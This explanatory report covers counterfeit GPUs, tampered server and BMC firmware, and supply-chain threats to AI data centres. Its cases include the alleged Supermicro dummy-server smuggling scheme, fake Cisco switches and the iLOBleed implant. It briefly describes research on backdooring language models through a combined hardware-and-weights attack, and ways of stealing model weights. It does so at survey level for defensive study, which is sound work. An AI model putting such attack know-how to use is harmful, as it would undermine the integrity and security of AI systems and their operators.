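# Counterfeit accelerators and compromised firmware in the AI hardware supply chain

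## AI accelerators, their firmware and the route from factory to data centre

An AI accelerator consists of a chip built to run the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), and the chip's memory and board. AI developers buy accelerators by the thousand, and a single training run can occupy them for weeks or months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few companies dominate the trade, such as NVIDIA in design and TSMC in fabrication. Many more firms handle the product, including memory makers, packaging plants, board assemblers, server builders, freight companies, brokers and repair shops.

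Anyone on that list could deceive the buyer or alter the goods. A counterfeit is a part whose origin, model, condition or quality someone has deliberately misrepresented. A tampered part is a genuine one that someone has altered without the maker's approval. The two require different checks because a counterfeiter wants the buyer's money, while a tamperer usually wants something from the machine once it is running.

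### Inside an AI server

The compute die at the centre of an accelerator is a piece of silicon a few centimetres across, with tens of billions of transistors or more. Stacks of memory chips beside it in the same package hold the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that encode what it can do. The package sits on a board, where voltage regulators convert the incoming power to the low voltage and very high current the die needs. A small flash memory chip stores the accelerator's firmware, the software that starts a device and controls its hardware beneath the operating system.

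NVIDIA's DGX B200 server holds eight accelerators. Its host processors run the operating system and send work to the accelerators, and its network cards connect the accelerators to storage and other servers. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer, lets operators control the server remotely. Each of these parts has its own firmware. The host processors' firmware, UEFI, starts them and loads the operating system. NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6* release notes for the DGX B200 list firmware for more than a dozen components. Several of these components come from other companies: power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, a data switch from Broadcom, and a signal repeater from Astera Labs.

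| Firmware | What it does | What control of it could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (VBIOS) | Starts the GPU and its memory, sets clock speeds and power limits, reports the model name | A false identity, harmful settings, possibly a way around the GPU's memory protections |
| UEFI | Starts the host processor and loads the operating system | Code that runs before the operating system and survives its reinstallation |
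| BMC | Lets operators switch the server on and off, see its console and replace firmware from afar | The same powers, even while the host processor is off |
| Network card | Moves data between the server, storage and other servers | Copies or alterations of unencrypted traffic, and often a path into the host's memory |
| Internal data switches | Carry data between processors, cards and accelerators | A position from which to disrupt that data, or read it where nobody has encrypted it |
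| Power supplies and start-up logic | Regulate power and start the parts in the right order | Shutdowns, intermittent faults, perhaps physical damage |

The BMC gives an intruder the widest access. Operators can install firmware on other components through its network interface, as NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains, so an intruder who takes over a BMC can do the same. Researchers have found serious flaws in several BMCs. The danger also grows with the size of the site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists BMCs and firmware management among the components whose compromise can cascade across a whole cluster. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* allows 85 minutes to update the components of the tray that holds the host processor one after another, including nearly 25 minutes for the BMC, which gives an operator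 with several thousand servers an obvious reason to delay updates.

### How a device checks its firmware

Because operators can rewrite firmware, other people can too. A device therefore needs a cryptographic way to distinguish the maker's code from anyone else's.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different number, and nobody has published a practical way to find a second file with the same number as the first. An operator can therefore detect even a single altered byte in a downloaded BMC update by hashing the file and comparing the result with the value on the maker's website.

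A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a private key. For firmware *m*, the maker computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)), where *H* is the hash function. The device holds the matching public key, computes *H*(*m*) itself and accepts the firmware only if Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) succeeds. If a reseller edits a GPU's firmware to report more memory than the card has, the hash changes and the maker's signature no longer matches.

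Secure boot checks signatures every time the device starts. Each piece of code verifies the signature on the next before handing over control, so a server with secure boot will not run a UEFI image that a thief has modified in a warehouse. A measurement is a hash of firmware or settings that the device records for later comparison, and it does not stop any code from running. If today's UEFI hash differs from the one the operator noted at delivery, and nobody has installed an update since, the change needs an explanation. In attestation, the device sends a verifier a signed report of its identity and measurements.

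All of these checks start from a root of trust, a component, usually fixed in hardware, that must behave correctly for any later check to be reliable. In the DGX B200, for instance, NVIDIA gives the BMC and the host processor's firmware an "external root of trust" each. If one of them were corrupt, the checks that depend on it would be worthless.

A valid signature shows only that the signer had the key. The code can still contain mistakes, and the key can be stolen. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting AI models, cites hundreds of malicious programs that used code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft. A defence that relies on firmware usually fails if an attacker takes over that firmware. *BARE-AI* (2026), for example, uses monitors already present in a chip to catch attacks that flip individual bits of a model's weights. An attacker who broke the secure boot chain and took over the trusted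 firmware would have access to the monitors' settings, and the chip would be no safer than without them.

High-end accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100 already have roots of trust, signed firmware and secure boot, at least "in some form", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). However, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host processor, and that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. The exclusion of physical attacks matters more here, because people in the supply chain have physical access to the chips.

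### Counterfeit, tampered and merely faulty

Counterfeit electronic parts are of several kinds. Recycled parts are taken from old equipment, cleaned up and offered as new. Re-marked parts carry a false label, or a false identity in their firmware, usually so that a cheap model can pass for an expensive one. Overproduced parts are units that a contract manufacturer makes beyond the designer's order and sells privately. They may be physically identical to authorised parts but may have skipped the designer's final tests. Rejects are parts that failed those tests but were sold instead of scrapped.

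Clones are copies that an unlicensed manufacturer makes from stolen or reverse-engineered designs. Copying a leading accelerator would require a leading-edge factory, so a buyer is more likely to receive cloned regulators, cables or memory modules than a cloned GPU. Any of these can come with forged papers, such as a false test record or certificate of origin, that make a bad part or a stolen good one appear legitimate.

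Tampering is a separate question from authenticity. A genuine GPU with rewritten firmware has been tampered with, and it is also counterfeit if the seller passes it off as a better model. A genuine part with an accidental flaw is neither tampered with nor counterfeit. LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability disclosed in January 2024 and listed among RAND's examples, let a malicious program read private GPU memory on the same system. The affected chips were authentic and unaltered, so an inspection for counterfeits would not have caught the flaw. Such a flaw needs a patch or, failing that, a different chip.

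### From design to the repair bench

Engineers design an accelerator by describing its circuits in a hardware language, adding ready-made circuit blocks bought from other firms, and using specialised software to turn the whole design into a layout. A dishonest engineer or block supplier could add a malicious circuit (a hardware trojan) at almost no material cost, and every chip of that model would contain it. The main difficulties for an attacker are getting someone into position and getting the circuit past the design firm's own reviews.

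The foundry prints the layout onto silicon through masks, patterned plates that cost millions of dollars a set for advanced chips. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker at this stage, either the foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks, who alters the design before fabrication so that the units that multiply and add wear out early. The chip passes the designer's final tests and starts making errors later. Such an attack takes rare skills and, at the foundry, probably several accomplices and altered masks. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor inserted during manufacturing can bypass all other security mechanisms, and *BARE-AI* acknowledges that this includes its own monitors. Fraud is far easier for the same staff, who need only run extra wafers or let failed dies out of the building.

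Engineers can alter a finished die by cutting and rejoining its wiring with a focused ion beam, one chip at a time. But the features of AI accelerators are now too fine for most of these tools to resolve, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which puts the threshold at manufacturing processes below about 7 nanometres.

Packaging plants join the die to its memory stacks and test the result. Their staff could fit inferior memory or pass a unit that failed testing, and an outsider would struggle to do either without the plant's machinery. At some point between the first wafer test and final assembly, the manufacturer must also give each chip a secret identity key. Anyone who kept a copy of the key could later imitate that chip, with no physical change for an inspector to find.

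Tampering becomes much cheaper from board assembly onward. The assembler solders the package, regulators and flash memory to the board and loads firmware. Substituting a cheaper regulator saves a little money on every unit. Rewriting a flash chip takes minutes with a device that costs tens of dollars, although secure boot should stop the altered code from running. The origin of components is another concern at this stage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, describes AI data centres' reliance on some Chinese-made components as a persistent weakness and urges governments to map it.

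Server builders handle accelerators, host processors, BMCs, network cards and the firmware on all of them. Some suppliers also handle the customer's model. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) studies a malicious supplier in that position, able to modify both the hardware and the weights before delivery. The attack is technically demanding, but the customer has already given the supplier the access it requires.

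Carriers, customs officers and warehouse staff then hold the goods for days or weeks. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the nervous system, describes how such people could tamper with electronics in general. They could swap a device for a counterfeit that looks the same, which takes little skill, or overwrite its firmware without leaving obvious marks. A loose accelerator card is much easier to swap unnoticed than a complete AI server, which weighs well over 100 kilograms.

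Resale adds brokers to the route. On the grey market, meaning resale outside the channels the manufacturer has authorised, a buyer may well receive a genuine part but no reliable record of who has held it. Re-marking a card takes only a new label and perhaps a firmware edit, and a dummy server that resembles a working one costs little more than its case. Repair shops have time, tools and a legitimate reason to open the equipment, so they could fit recycled components or send back a different unit from the one they received. A dishonest customer can return an old card in the new one's box, and if the seller restocks it without checking the serial number, the next buyer receives the old card.

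An attacker therefore has to choose between reaching many machines and targeting particular ones. Altering the design or the masks affects thousands of machines, but the attacker has little control over whose they are. In a warehouse, an attacker can use shipping labels to target one AI company, but somebody has to open every box.

### Fraud, sabotage and theft

A fraudster wants to be paid and has no interest in what the server computes, so the goods only have to work until they pass the buyer's acceptance tests and the payment clears. The buyer gets less memory or speed than the invoice lists, or worn parts that fail early. Early failure does more harm in AI than in most computing, because the accelerators in a training run work in step and one dead unit can stop the job until operators replace it and restart from a saved copy.

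Saboteurs, most obviously rival states and competitors, need the machine to keep running but work badly. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories write that attackers' objectives are moving from familiar ones such as gaining higher privileges on a network toward slowing an AI system down, flooding its output with false positives or lowering its accuracy. The wear-out attack on arithmetic units would lower accuracy. The co-attack on language models is subtler because it splits the sabotage between small edits to the model and a trojan in the accelerator, in the hope that separate inspections of the model and the chip will each find nothing.

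The third kind of attacker wants to steal the model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, and RAND stresses that whoever holds a model's weights can run it without restrictions or monitoring for a tiny fraction of the training cost. But the thief also has to get the weights out of the server. The accelerator holds them unencrypted while it computes, but it normally reaches the outside world only through other parts of the server, so the BMC and the network cards are better targets. The weights of frontier models also run to terabytes, which many experts consider too much to leak whole through stray signals such as power use or radio emissions. However, the key that decrypts the weights is only a few hundred bits long, and those signals could reveal it.

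### How security researchers rank the threat

The reference point for ranking these attacks is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored the chance that a single operation would succeed with each, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Their scale of attackers, or "operational capacities", has five steps:

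- OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is a team of ten with months and up to $1 million, or else an insider.
- OC4 is a team of a hundred with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state.
- OC5 is a thousand people with years, up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of anything public.

| Route of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
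|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside firms that can reach the organisation's data or systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Penetration of physically protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

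By these numbers, a criminal group has a better-than-even chance of succeeding through the supply chain, and a state agency has a chance of more than 80%. The numbers cover much more than tampering with accelerators, so they shouldn't be read as the odds that an accelerator arrives altered. The "services and equipment" row covers GPUs, office printers, chat software and the wiring in the walls, and its examples include the breach of the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system. The machine-learning row includes GPU hardware as a possible target, but all three incidents that RAND lists under it involved software. RAND also assumes a victim with only basic security, and counts an operation as a success even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights.

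Experts in the study disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks, more than about ordinary hacking. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, so the absence of a published case involving accelerators is weak evidence that they are safe.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker of the same number. At SL1, an organisation uses modern devices with a root of trust. SL3 adds "security-minded hardware sourcing", and SL4 calls for audited source code and validation for the organisation's hardware. SL5 calls for hardware that the organisation develops itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach.

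The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which the non-profit SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, aims to make security level 5 (SL5) reachable by 2028 or 2029. It assumes the strongest attacker RAND considered, with a thousand people and a billion dollars. RAND considered only the theft of weights, but the draft also covers the integrity and availability of models and research, so an accelerator corrupting a training run counts as a security failure even if nothing is stolen.

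Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm among other things that the chips reject unsigned firmware and keep the host out of protected memory. Such a test would expose a missing or broken feature, but probably not a trojan that stays dormant until triggered, or a single altered card outside the sample. In the same draft, they ask companies to use several suppliers where feasible, and allow substitute precautions where the market is too narrow, as it is for leading accelerators. They also put hardware procurement among the tasks to plan years ahead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on protecting research know-how, gives the same advice about supply-chain verification to any organisation that may one day need the top two levels.

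## Reported cases of counterfeit GPUs, fake memory and dummy servers

Nobody has publicly confirmed finding a counterfeit accelerator in use in an AI company's cluster. Fraudsters have sold fake consumer graphics cards and memory modules, and US prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a warehouse with dummy AI servers to deceive inspectors. The server case involves by far the most money, and prosecutors have described it in unusual detail.

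### Graphics cards

NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 4090 in 2022 as a gaming card. Many people also buy it to run AI models at home or in small offices, because it has 24 gigabytes of fast memory and its launch price of $1,599 was a small fraction of what a data-centre accelerator costs. Fake 4090s came to light in 2026. On some, a counterfeiter had re-engraved the chip with a 4090's markings. Others had a piece of plastic in place of the die.

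A card with a plastic die cannot start, so the buyer discovers the fraud on first plugging it in. The cooler hides the plastic, and few buyers will remove the cooler before paying. Re-engraving a chip with a false model code can fool people who do, such as repairers and experienced second-hand dealers, who check the code. But it doesn't make the chip faster, so a cheaper chip, if it works at all, will run well below the speed of a 4090 in any benchmark.

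Counterfeiters used to rely more on rewriting the firmware of cheap, outdated cards so that the computer displayed the name of a newer model. GPU-Z, a free diagnostic program, has flagged many such cards since 2018 by reading the chip's own identity instead of the name in the firmware. NVIDIA's signature checks make rewriting firmware harder on recent cards, which may be one reason counterfeiters have turned to engraving.

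### Memory modules

DDR5 is the current standard for main memory in PCs and servers. Counterfeit DDR5 spread during the memory shortage of 2026, when high prices made fakes more profitable and tempted buyers to try unfamiliar sellers.

A memory module is a circuit board with a row of memory chips and an extra chip that stores details such as the module's capacity, speed and maker. The computer reads these details at start-up to configure the memory. A counterfeiter can therefore put slow or rejected chips under a well-known brand's label and rewrite the stored details to match. A test program that writes a different value to every address and reads them all back reveals missing capacity within minutes. Slow or unreliable chips are harder to catch because they may produce errors only when hot or under heavy load, so finding them can take hours of testing.

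Fake PC memory cannot be used in an AI server, because servers take a different type of module. But the same counterfeiting method would work on server modules, and an AI server has dozens of sockets for them. An operator who buys replacement modules from whichever broker has stock takes much the same risk as a PC owner. The accelerator's own memory is much harder to replace because it is inside the chip's package.

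### The repair and resale trade

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a large grey market has developed in response. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* cites a *Financial Times* estimate that China obtained about $1 billion of advanced AI processors in the three months after one tightening of the rules.

An NVIDIA spokesperson said the company provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). Independent workshops in China and elsewhere in Asia repair broken machines instead, often with parts salvaged from dead boards.

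Some workshops also rebuild cards. They remove the processor and memory from an RTX 4090, solder them to a new board with twice the memory, and fit a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit side by side in a server. Most buyers know the cards are rebuilt and want the extra memory. Such a card is a tampered part, and also a counterfeit if the seller hides its history. It has no warranty, and the heat stress from each round of soldering may shorten the chip's life.

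The rebuilding leaves behind genuine 4090 boards and coolers with no processor. If a fraudster adds a plastic die to one of these, every part of the card that the buyer can see is genuine.

Looser export rules may shrink this market. According to The Next Web, the White House announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of certain chips to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of earlier-generation AI hardware case by case in January 2026. Buyers who can order from NVIDIA have little reason to pay a smuggler, although the newest chips would still be worth smuggling.

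### The dummy servers

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men connected with the company of conspiring to send servers with NVIDIA chips to China without the licence that US law requires. Supermicro is not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

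The fullest official account, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, is a press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, which describes everything in it as allegations. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as though for the firm's own use. According to the release, Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

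Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the department, though news reports often give that figure as the value of the smuggled goods. The department's figure for diverted servers is at least $510 million, and it covers only late April to mid-May 2025. Servers with eight of these GPUs plausibly cost $300,000 to $500,000 each, so $510 million would buy about 1,000 to 1,700 of them and $2.5 billion about 5,000 to 8,300. An FBI official's reference in the same release to "hundreds of servers" therefore looks low.

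#### How the audits went

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled what auditors could reach, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. According to a passage of the indictment quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the defendants also drafted false answers to questions about Company-1 and pressured members of the compliance team.

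The defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouse, where an auditor would expect to find the servers, with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's products, and showed them during Supermicro's August 2025 audit. At one company audit, Sun allegedly gave photographs and videos of the dummies to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, as Scannell reported in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*.

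In December 2025, the US Commerce Department itself came to check on the servers. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for the visit. They unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck labels on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything in Supermicro packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

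| Check | What the examiner had to go on | What that left open |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's review of orders | Documents naming Company-1 as the end user | Who was really paying for and receiving the servers |
| Supermicro's check on storage | Leases for data-centre space | Whether the space existed and had power |
| Supermicro's audit of August 2025 | Rows of what looked like its own servers | Whether any of them worked |
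| Remote viewing by an auditor | Photographs and videos from Sun | Everything outside the frame, and whether the machines worked |
| Commerce Department inspection of December 2025 | Boxes, machines, serial numbers and Sun's answers | Whether the labels belonged to the machines |

In its release, the Justice Department does not describe any examiner opening a server or switching one on, either of which would have exposed a dummy. It describes the December preparations only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the Commerce officer was deceived. It also does not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme.

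Fortune (2026) quotes a comment that the compliance function apparently failed to detect the scheme. The prosecutors' account only partly supports that criticism. Compliance staff rightly asked whether Company-1 could really be using so many servers, but people senior to them allegedly helped to supply false answers. A better inspection method would have helped only if the company had let independent inspectors use it.

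#### What has been proved

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His plea establishes only his own guilt on those counts, not that Liaw or Chang took part or that every detail in the indictment is correct.

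Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial, originally set for November 2026, is now due in March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang remains at large.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case in a new indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao, who is also a fugitive, allegedly placed server orders through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, and for customers in China. One of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department's statements in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

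Supermicro says its employees deceived it. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told stakeholders that the alleged conduct broke company policy. The company's independent directors opened an investigation that also covers its export compliance programme. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

Company-1 paid for the servers, so Supermicro did not lose their value as it would have in a theft. Its shareholders lost money, however, when the stock fell 33% the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, according to CFO Dive.

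#### Labels and photographs as evidence

The dummies were meant for inspectors. They would not have fooled most buyers, who find out within minutes of installing a server whether it works. But a buyer who pays a broker based on photographs, or keeps spare servers boxed up for months, could, like the inspectors, mistake a dummy for a server worth several hundred thousand dollars. So could a lender who accepts GPUs as security for a loan and checks on them by visiting a warehouse.

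A serial number is particularly weak evidence because it is only text and can be copied. An auditor normally compares the numbers on the machines with the manufacturer's list of what it shipped. The Justice Department does not specify whether the labels in the warehouse were taken from the real servers or printed, but either kind would pass this check because the numbers are genuine. Looking up a number in the manufacturer's warranty database would also suggest that the machine is genuine.

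Copying leaves two machines with the same number. The manufacturer could notice if the owner of the real server asked for support under a number that an auditor had just recorded in another country. This rarely happens with diverted servers, because NVIDIA does not support them and their owners have good reason not to ask.

Reading the serial number electronically from a running server is a better test than reading the sticker, because a hollow case has no stored number to read. Someone with enough access may still be able to rewrite the number stored in a working server. To pass this check, the smugglers would have needed thousands of working machines, or at least thousands of working management controllers, which would have made the deception more expensive.

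Photographs are also weak evidence because the person under inspection usually takes them. An auditor can ask for a handwritten code in the picture to show that it is recent, but the picture still cannot show that a server contains GPUs. Thousands of servers of the same model look alike, so the same few machines could appear in many photographs.

*The dummy server and the chip war* argues that the whole export control system shares this fault, since it checks goods mainly at the point of sale and first shipment, then relies on the buyer's word. NVIDIA disagrees and calls the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". Prosecutors did bring the case, but they say smugglers had already moved half a billion dollars of servers in about three weeks. Other prosecutions suggest that the case is not isolated. About a week before Sun's plea, US prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending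 $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reported.

### How common counterfeits are

The best-known count of counterfeit electronics comes from a US Commerce Department survey of 387 companies and government bodies in the defence supply chain. They reported 3,868 counterfeit incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008, an increase of 142%. An incident could involve one part or thousands, so the survey does not show how many fake parts were in circulation. Some of the increase may have come from better detection.

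In 2012, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and bought 16 electronic parts from online sellers. None was legitimate. For four of the orders, the investigators had invented the part number, and sellers sent them parts anyway. Most of the other orders were for obsolete or hard-to-find parts, which attract counterfeiters because the original manufacturer can no longer supply them. Leading accelerators are still in production, but during a shortage, buyers who cannot wait for the manufacturer have to go to a broker, as buyers of obsolete parts do.

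None of these figures covers AI accelerators, and there are good reasons to expect under-reporting. Consumer fakes come to light when a repairer opens a card, buyers compare experiences online, or police intervene, as they did in a counterfeit card case in China. An AI company that bought fakes would have to admit to its customers and investors that its purchasing had failed if it reported them, so it might prefer to get a refund quietly.

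A company might not realise that a part was counterfeit, because accelerators often fail in normal use. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them caused by problems with the GPUs or their memory. A technician who removes a dead card from a cluster of that size usually sends it back for replacement without asking whether it was new when it arrived, so the failures of a few recycled cards could easily be mistaken for ordinary ones.

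### From consumer cards to data centres

Counterfeiters have a strong financial reason to move from gaming cards to data-centre accelerators. A single accelerator can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so one successful fake would earn as much as a dozen or more fake 4090s. Counterfeit network switches have already reached working networks, so professional buyers can be fooled.

However, the largest AI companies buy from NVIDIA, server builders or other authorised suppliers, so anonymous sellers have few chances to supply them. They also stress-test new machines for hours or days before accepting them. A card with a plastic die would fail immediately, and a slower chip would be easy to spot in a comparison with thousands of identical ones. No known counterfeiter can clone a working accelerator. Many data-centre GPUs also come as modules mounted on a shared board inside a complete server,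 so there are few loose cards to swap.

The consumer cases are therefore a poor guide to what a large data centre should expect. It is more likely to receive a real accelerator with a false history, such as a used or repaired unit sold as new, which would pass a quick performance test because it is the right chip. Smaller companies are more exposed because they buy loose cards, often second-hand and in quantities too small to get a manufacturer's attention, and may have no identical machines to compare them with. Customers who rent GPUs over the internet never see the hardware, so a dishonest provider could misreport which model they are using.

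## Firmware tampering: known incidents, disputed claims and measured exposure

Network switches sold under Cisco's name are the best-documented case of counterfeiters altering hardware to defeat a security check. The evidence for other kinds of firmware tampering varies widely, and news reports often describe a flaw as if it were an attack. A flaw is a mistake in a design or its code that an attacker could use, and it is called exploited once attackers have used it on somebody's machine. Firmware altered before delivery is a separate danger, because the machine arrives compromised even if its design is sound. Nobody has publicly documented an AI accelerator that arrived with malicious firmware.

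### The fake Cisco switches

In autumn 2019, some of an IT company's network switches stopped working after a software update. The Finnish security company F-Secure took two of them apart, compared them with a genuine Cisco Catalyst 2960-X, and published its findings in July 2020 as *The Fake Cisco*.

A genuine switch of this model checks at start-up that its software comes from Cisco. On one fake, the counterfeiters had soldered on a small circuit that changed a few bytes of data on their way from a memory chip to the processor. The change exploited a mistake in the processor's permanent start-up code, which no software update can correct, and made the processor skip the check. On the other fake, the circuit was part of the board's layout, which suggests that the counterfeiters were producing such boards in quantity.

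F-Secure searched for a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to take control, and found none. The counterfeiters apparently only wanted Cisco's software to run on their copies. But with the check disabled, the copies would also have run software modified by a spy. F-Secure sold security testing and had a commercial interest in publicising the case, though reporting a backdoor would probably have alarmed customers more.

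The owner discovered the counterfeit switches only because they failed after an update. If the counterfeiters had planned better for updates, the switches might have stayed in service for years.

Onur Aksoy, a Florida resident prosecuted for selling such equipment, ran at least 19 companies and about 25 shops on Amazon and eBay. According to US prosecutors, his suppliers in China and Hong Kong modified old, cheaper Cisco devices, often second-hand, to look like new and more expensive models. Some had added parts that bypassed Cisco's licence and authenticity checks. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments bound for his companies between 2014 and 2022. Cisco sent him seven letters demanding that he stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents.

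Hospitals, schools and the US military bought Aksoy's altered network devices, and some ended up in systems that supported combat aircraft. Aksoy pleaded guilty in June 2023, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The case is strong evidence that altered network hardware reached sensitive sites. But prosecutors charged him with fraud and trafficking in counterfeit goods, and did not allege that anyone had used the devices to spy.

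### The implant in HPE servers

In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malicious firmware it had found in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. It called the implant iLOBleed, after iLO, HPE's name for its BMC. The infected servers had iLO 4, the fourth generation of the controller. HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, dates the implant to about 2020 in *Lights Out* (2026), his slides from the Black Hat security conference.

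The intruders had modified HPE's own firmware and added code that could wipe the server's disks repeatedly. When an administrator tried to install an update, the implant blocked it but reported success and displayed the new version number. However, HPE had redesigned the controller's web page in later versions, so an infected server showed the new version number on the old page. An administrator who knew both designs could spot the mismatch.

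Amnpardaz did not establish how the intruders got in. HPE had already published fixes for serious flaws in iLO 4, and an attacker could have exploited one of those flaws over the network or through the server's operating system. Tampering after delivery is therefore more likely than tampering in the factory or in transit. The public evidence comes largely from this one company, which sells antivirus software, although its analysis included detailed comparisons of the original and altered code.

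### Why reinstalling the operating system does not help

A server's UEFI and BMC firmware are stored on flash memory chips on the motherboard, separate from the disks that hold the operating system. An ordinary reinstallation of the operating system does not change this firmware, and neither does replacing the disks.

Firmware often carries out its own update, overwriting the flash chip that stores it. If the existing firmware is malicious, it can skip the write and report success, as iLOBleed did. To be certain the update was applied, a technician has to rewrite the chip from outside, or the server needs a separate root of trust that checks the chip's contents before anything runs.

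Malicious UEFI code survives reinstallation of the operating system and can alter each new installation as it loads. heise online's *AMI Aptio BIOS* describes an old flaw in UEFI firmware from AMI, which many server makers use. An attacker who already controls the operating system can use the flaw to enter a more privileged processor mode, turn off the flash chip's write protection and install a backdoor.

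Signature checks should block malicious firmware, but they can have flaws. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports that researchers at the firmware-security company Binarly found a way to make Supermicro BMCs accept malicious firmware as genuine. An attacker must already control the BMC to exploit these flaws, but could then use them to keep access to the server.

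#### What an intruder can reach on the accelerator

An intruder who controls the BMC can cut an accelerator's power or lower its power limit to slow a training run. They can also send the accelerator new firmware. The accelerator's signature check should reject firmware its maker has not signed, but it might accept an older signed version with a known flaw if the maker has not blocked downgrades.

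The accelerator's memory is harder to reach. Researchers showed in 2019 that the iLO 4 controller could read and write part of the host's memory without the operating system noticing, and used this to recover encryption keys from a server that malware had locked. Moore found such access more difficult on the ASPEED chips used in many other makers' BMCs, and a properly configured host can block it. Even full access to host memory would not include the GPU's memory, but it could expose a model's weights as they pass through the host from storage to the GPU, unless they were encrypted at that point. Copying the weights out would also take time. Many BMCs have a one-gigabit-per-second network port, which would take more than two hours to transfer a terabyte even if the BMC's small processor could keep up.

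Malicious UEFI code is more dangerous to the model because it can take over the operating system, which runs the GPU's driver. An intruder who controls the driver can normally read whatever the GPU holds. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is meant to prevent this even when the host is compromised, and customers rely on attestation to confirm that the mode is on.

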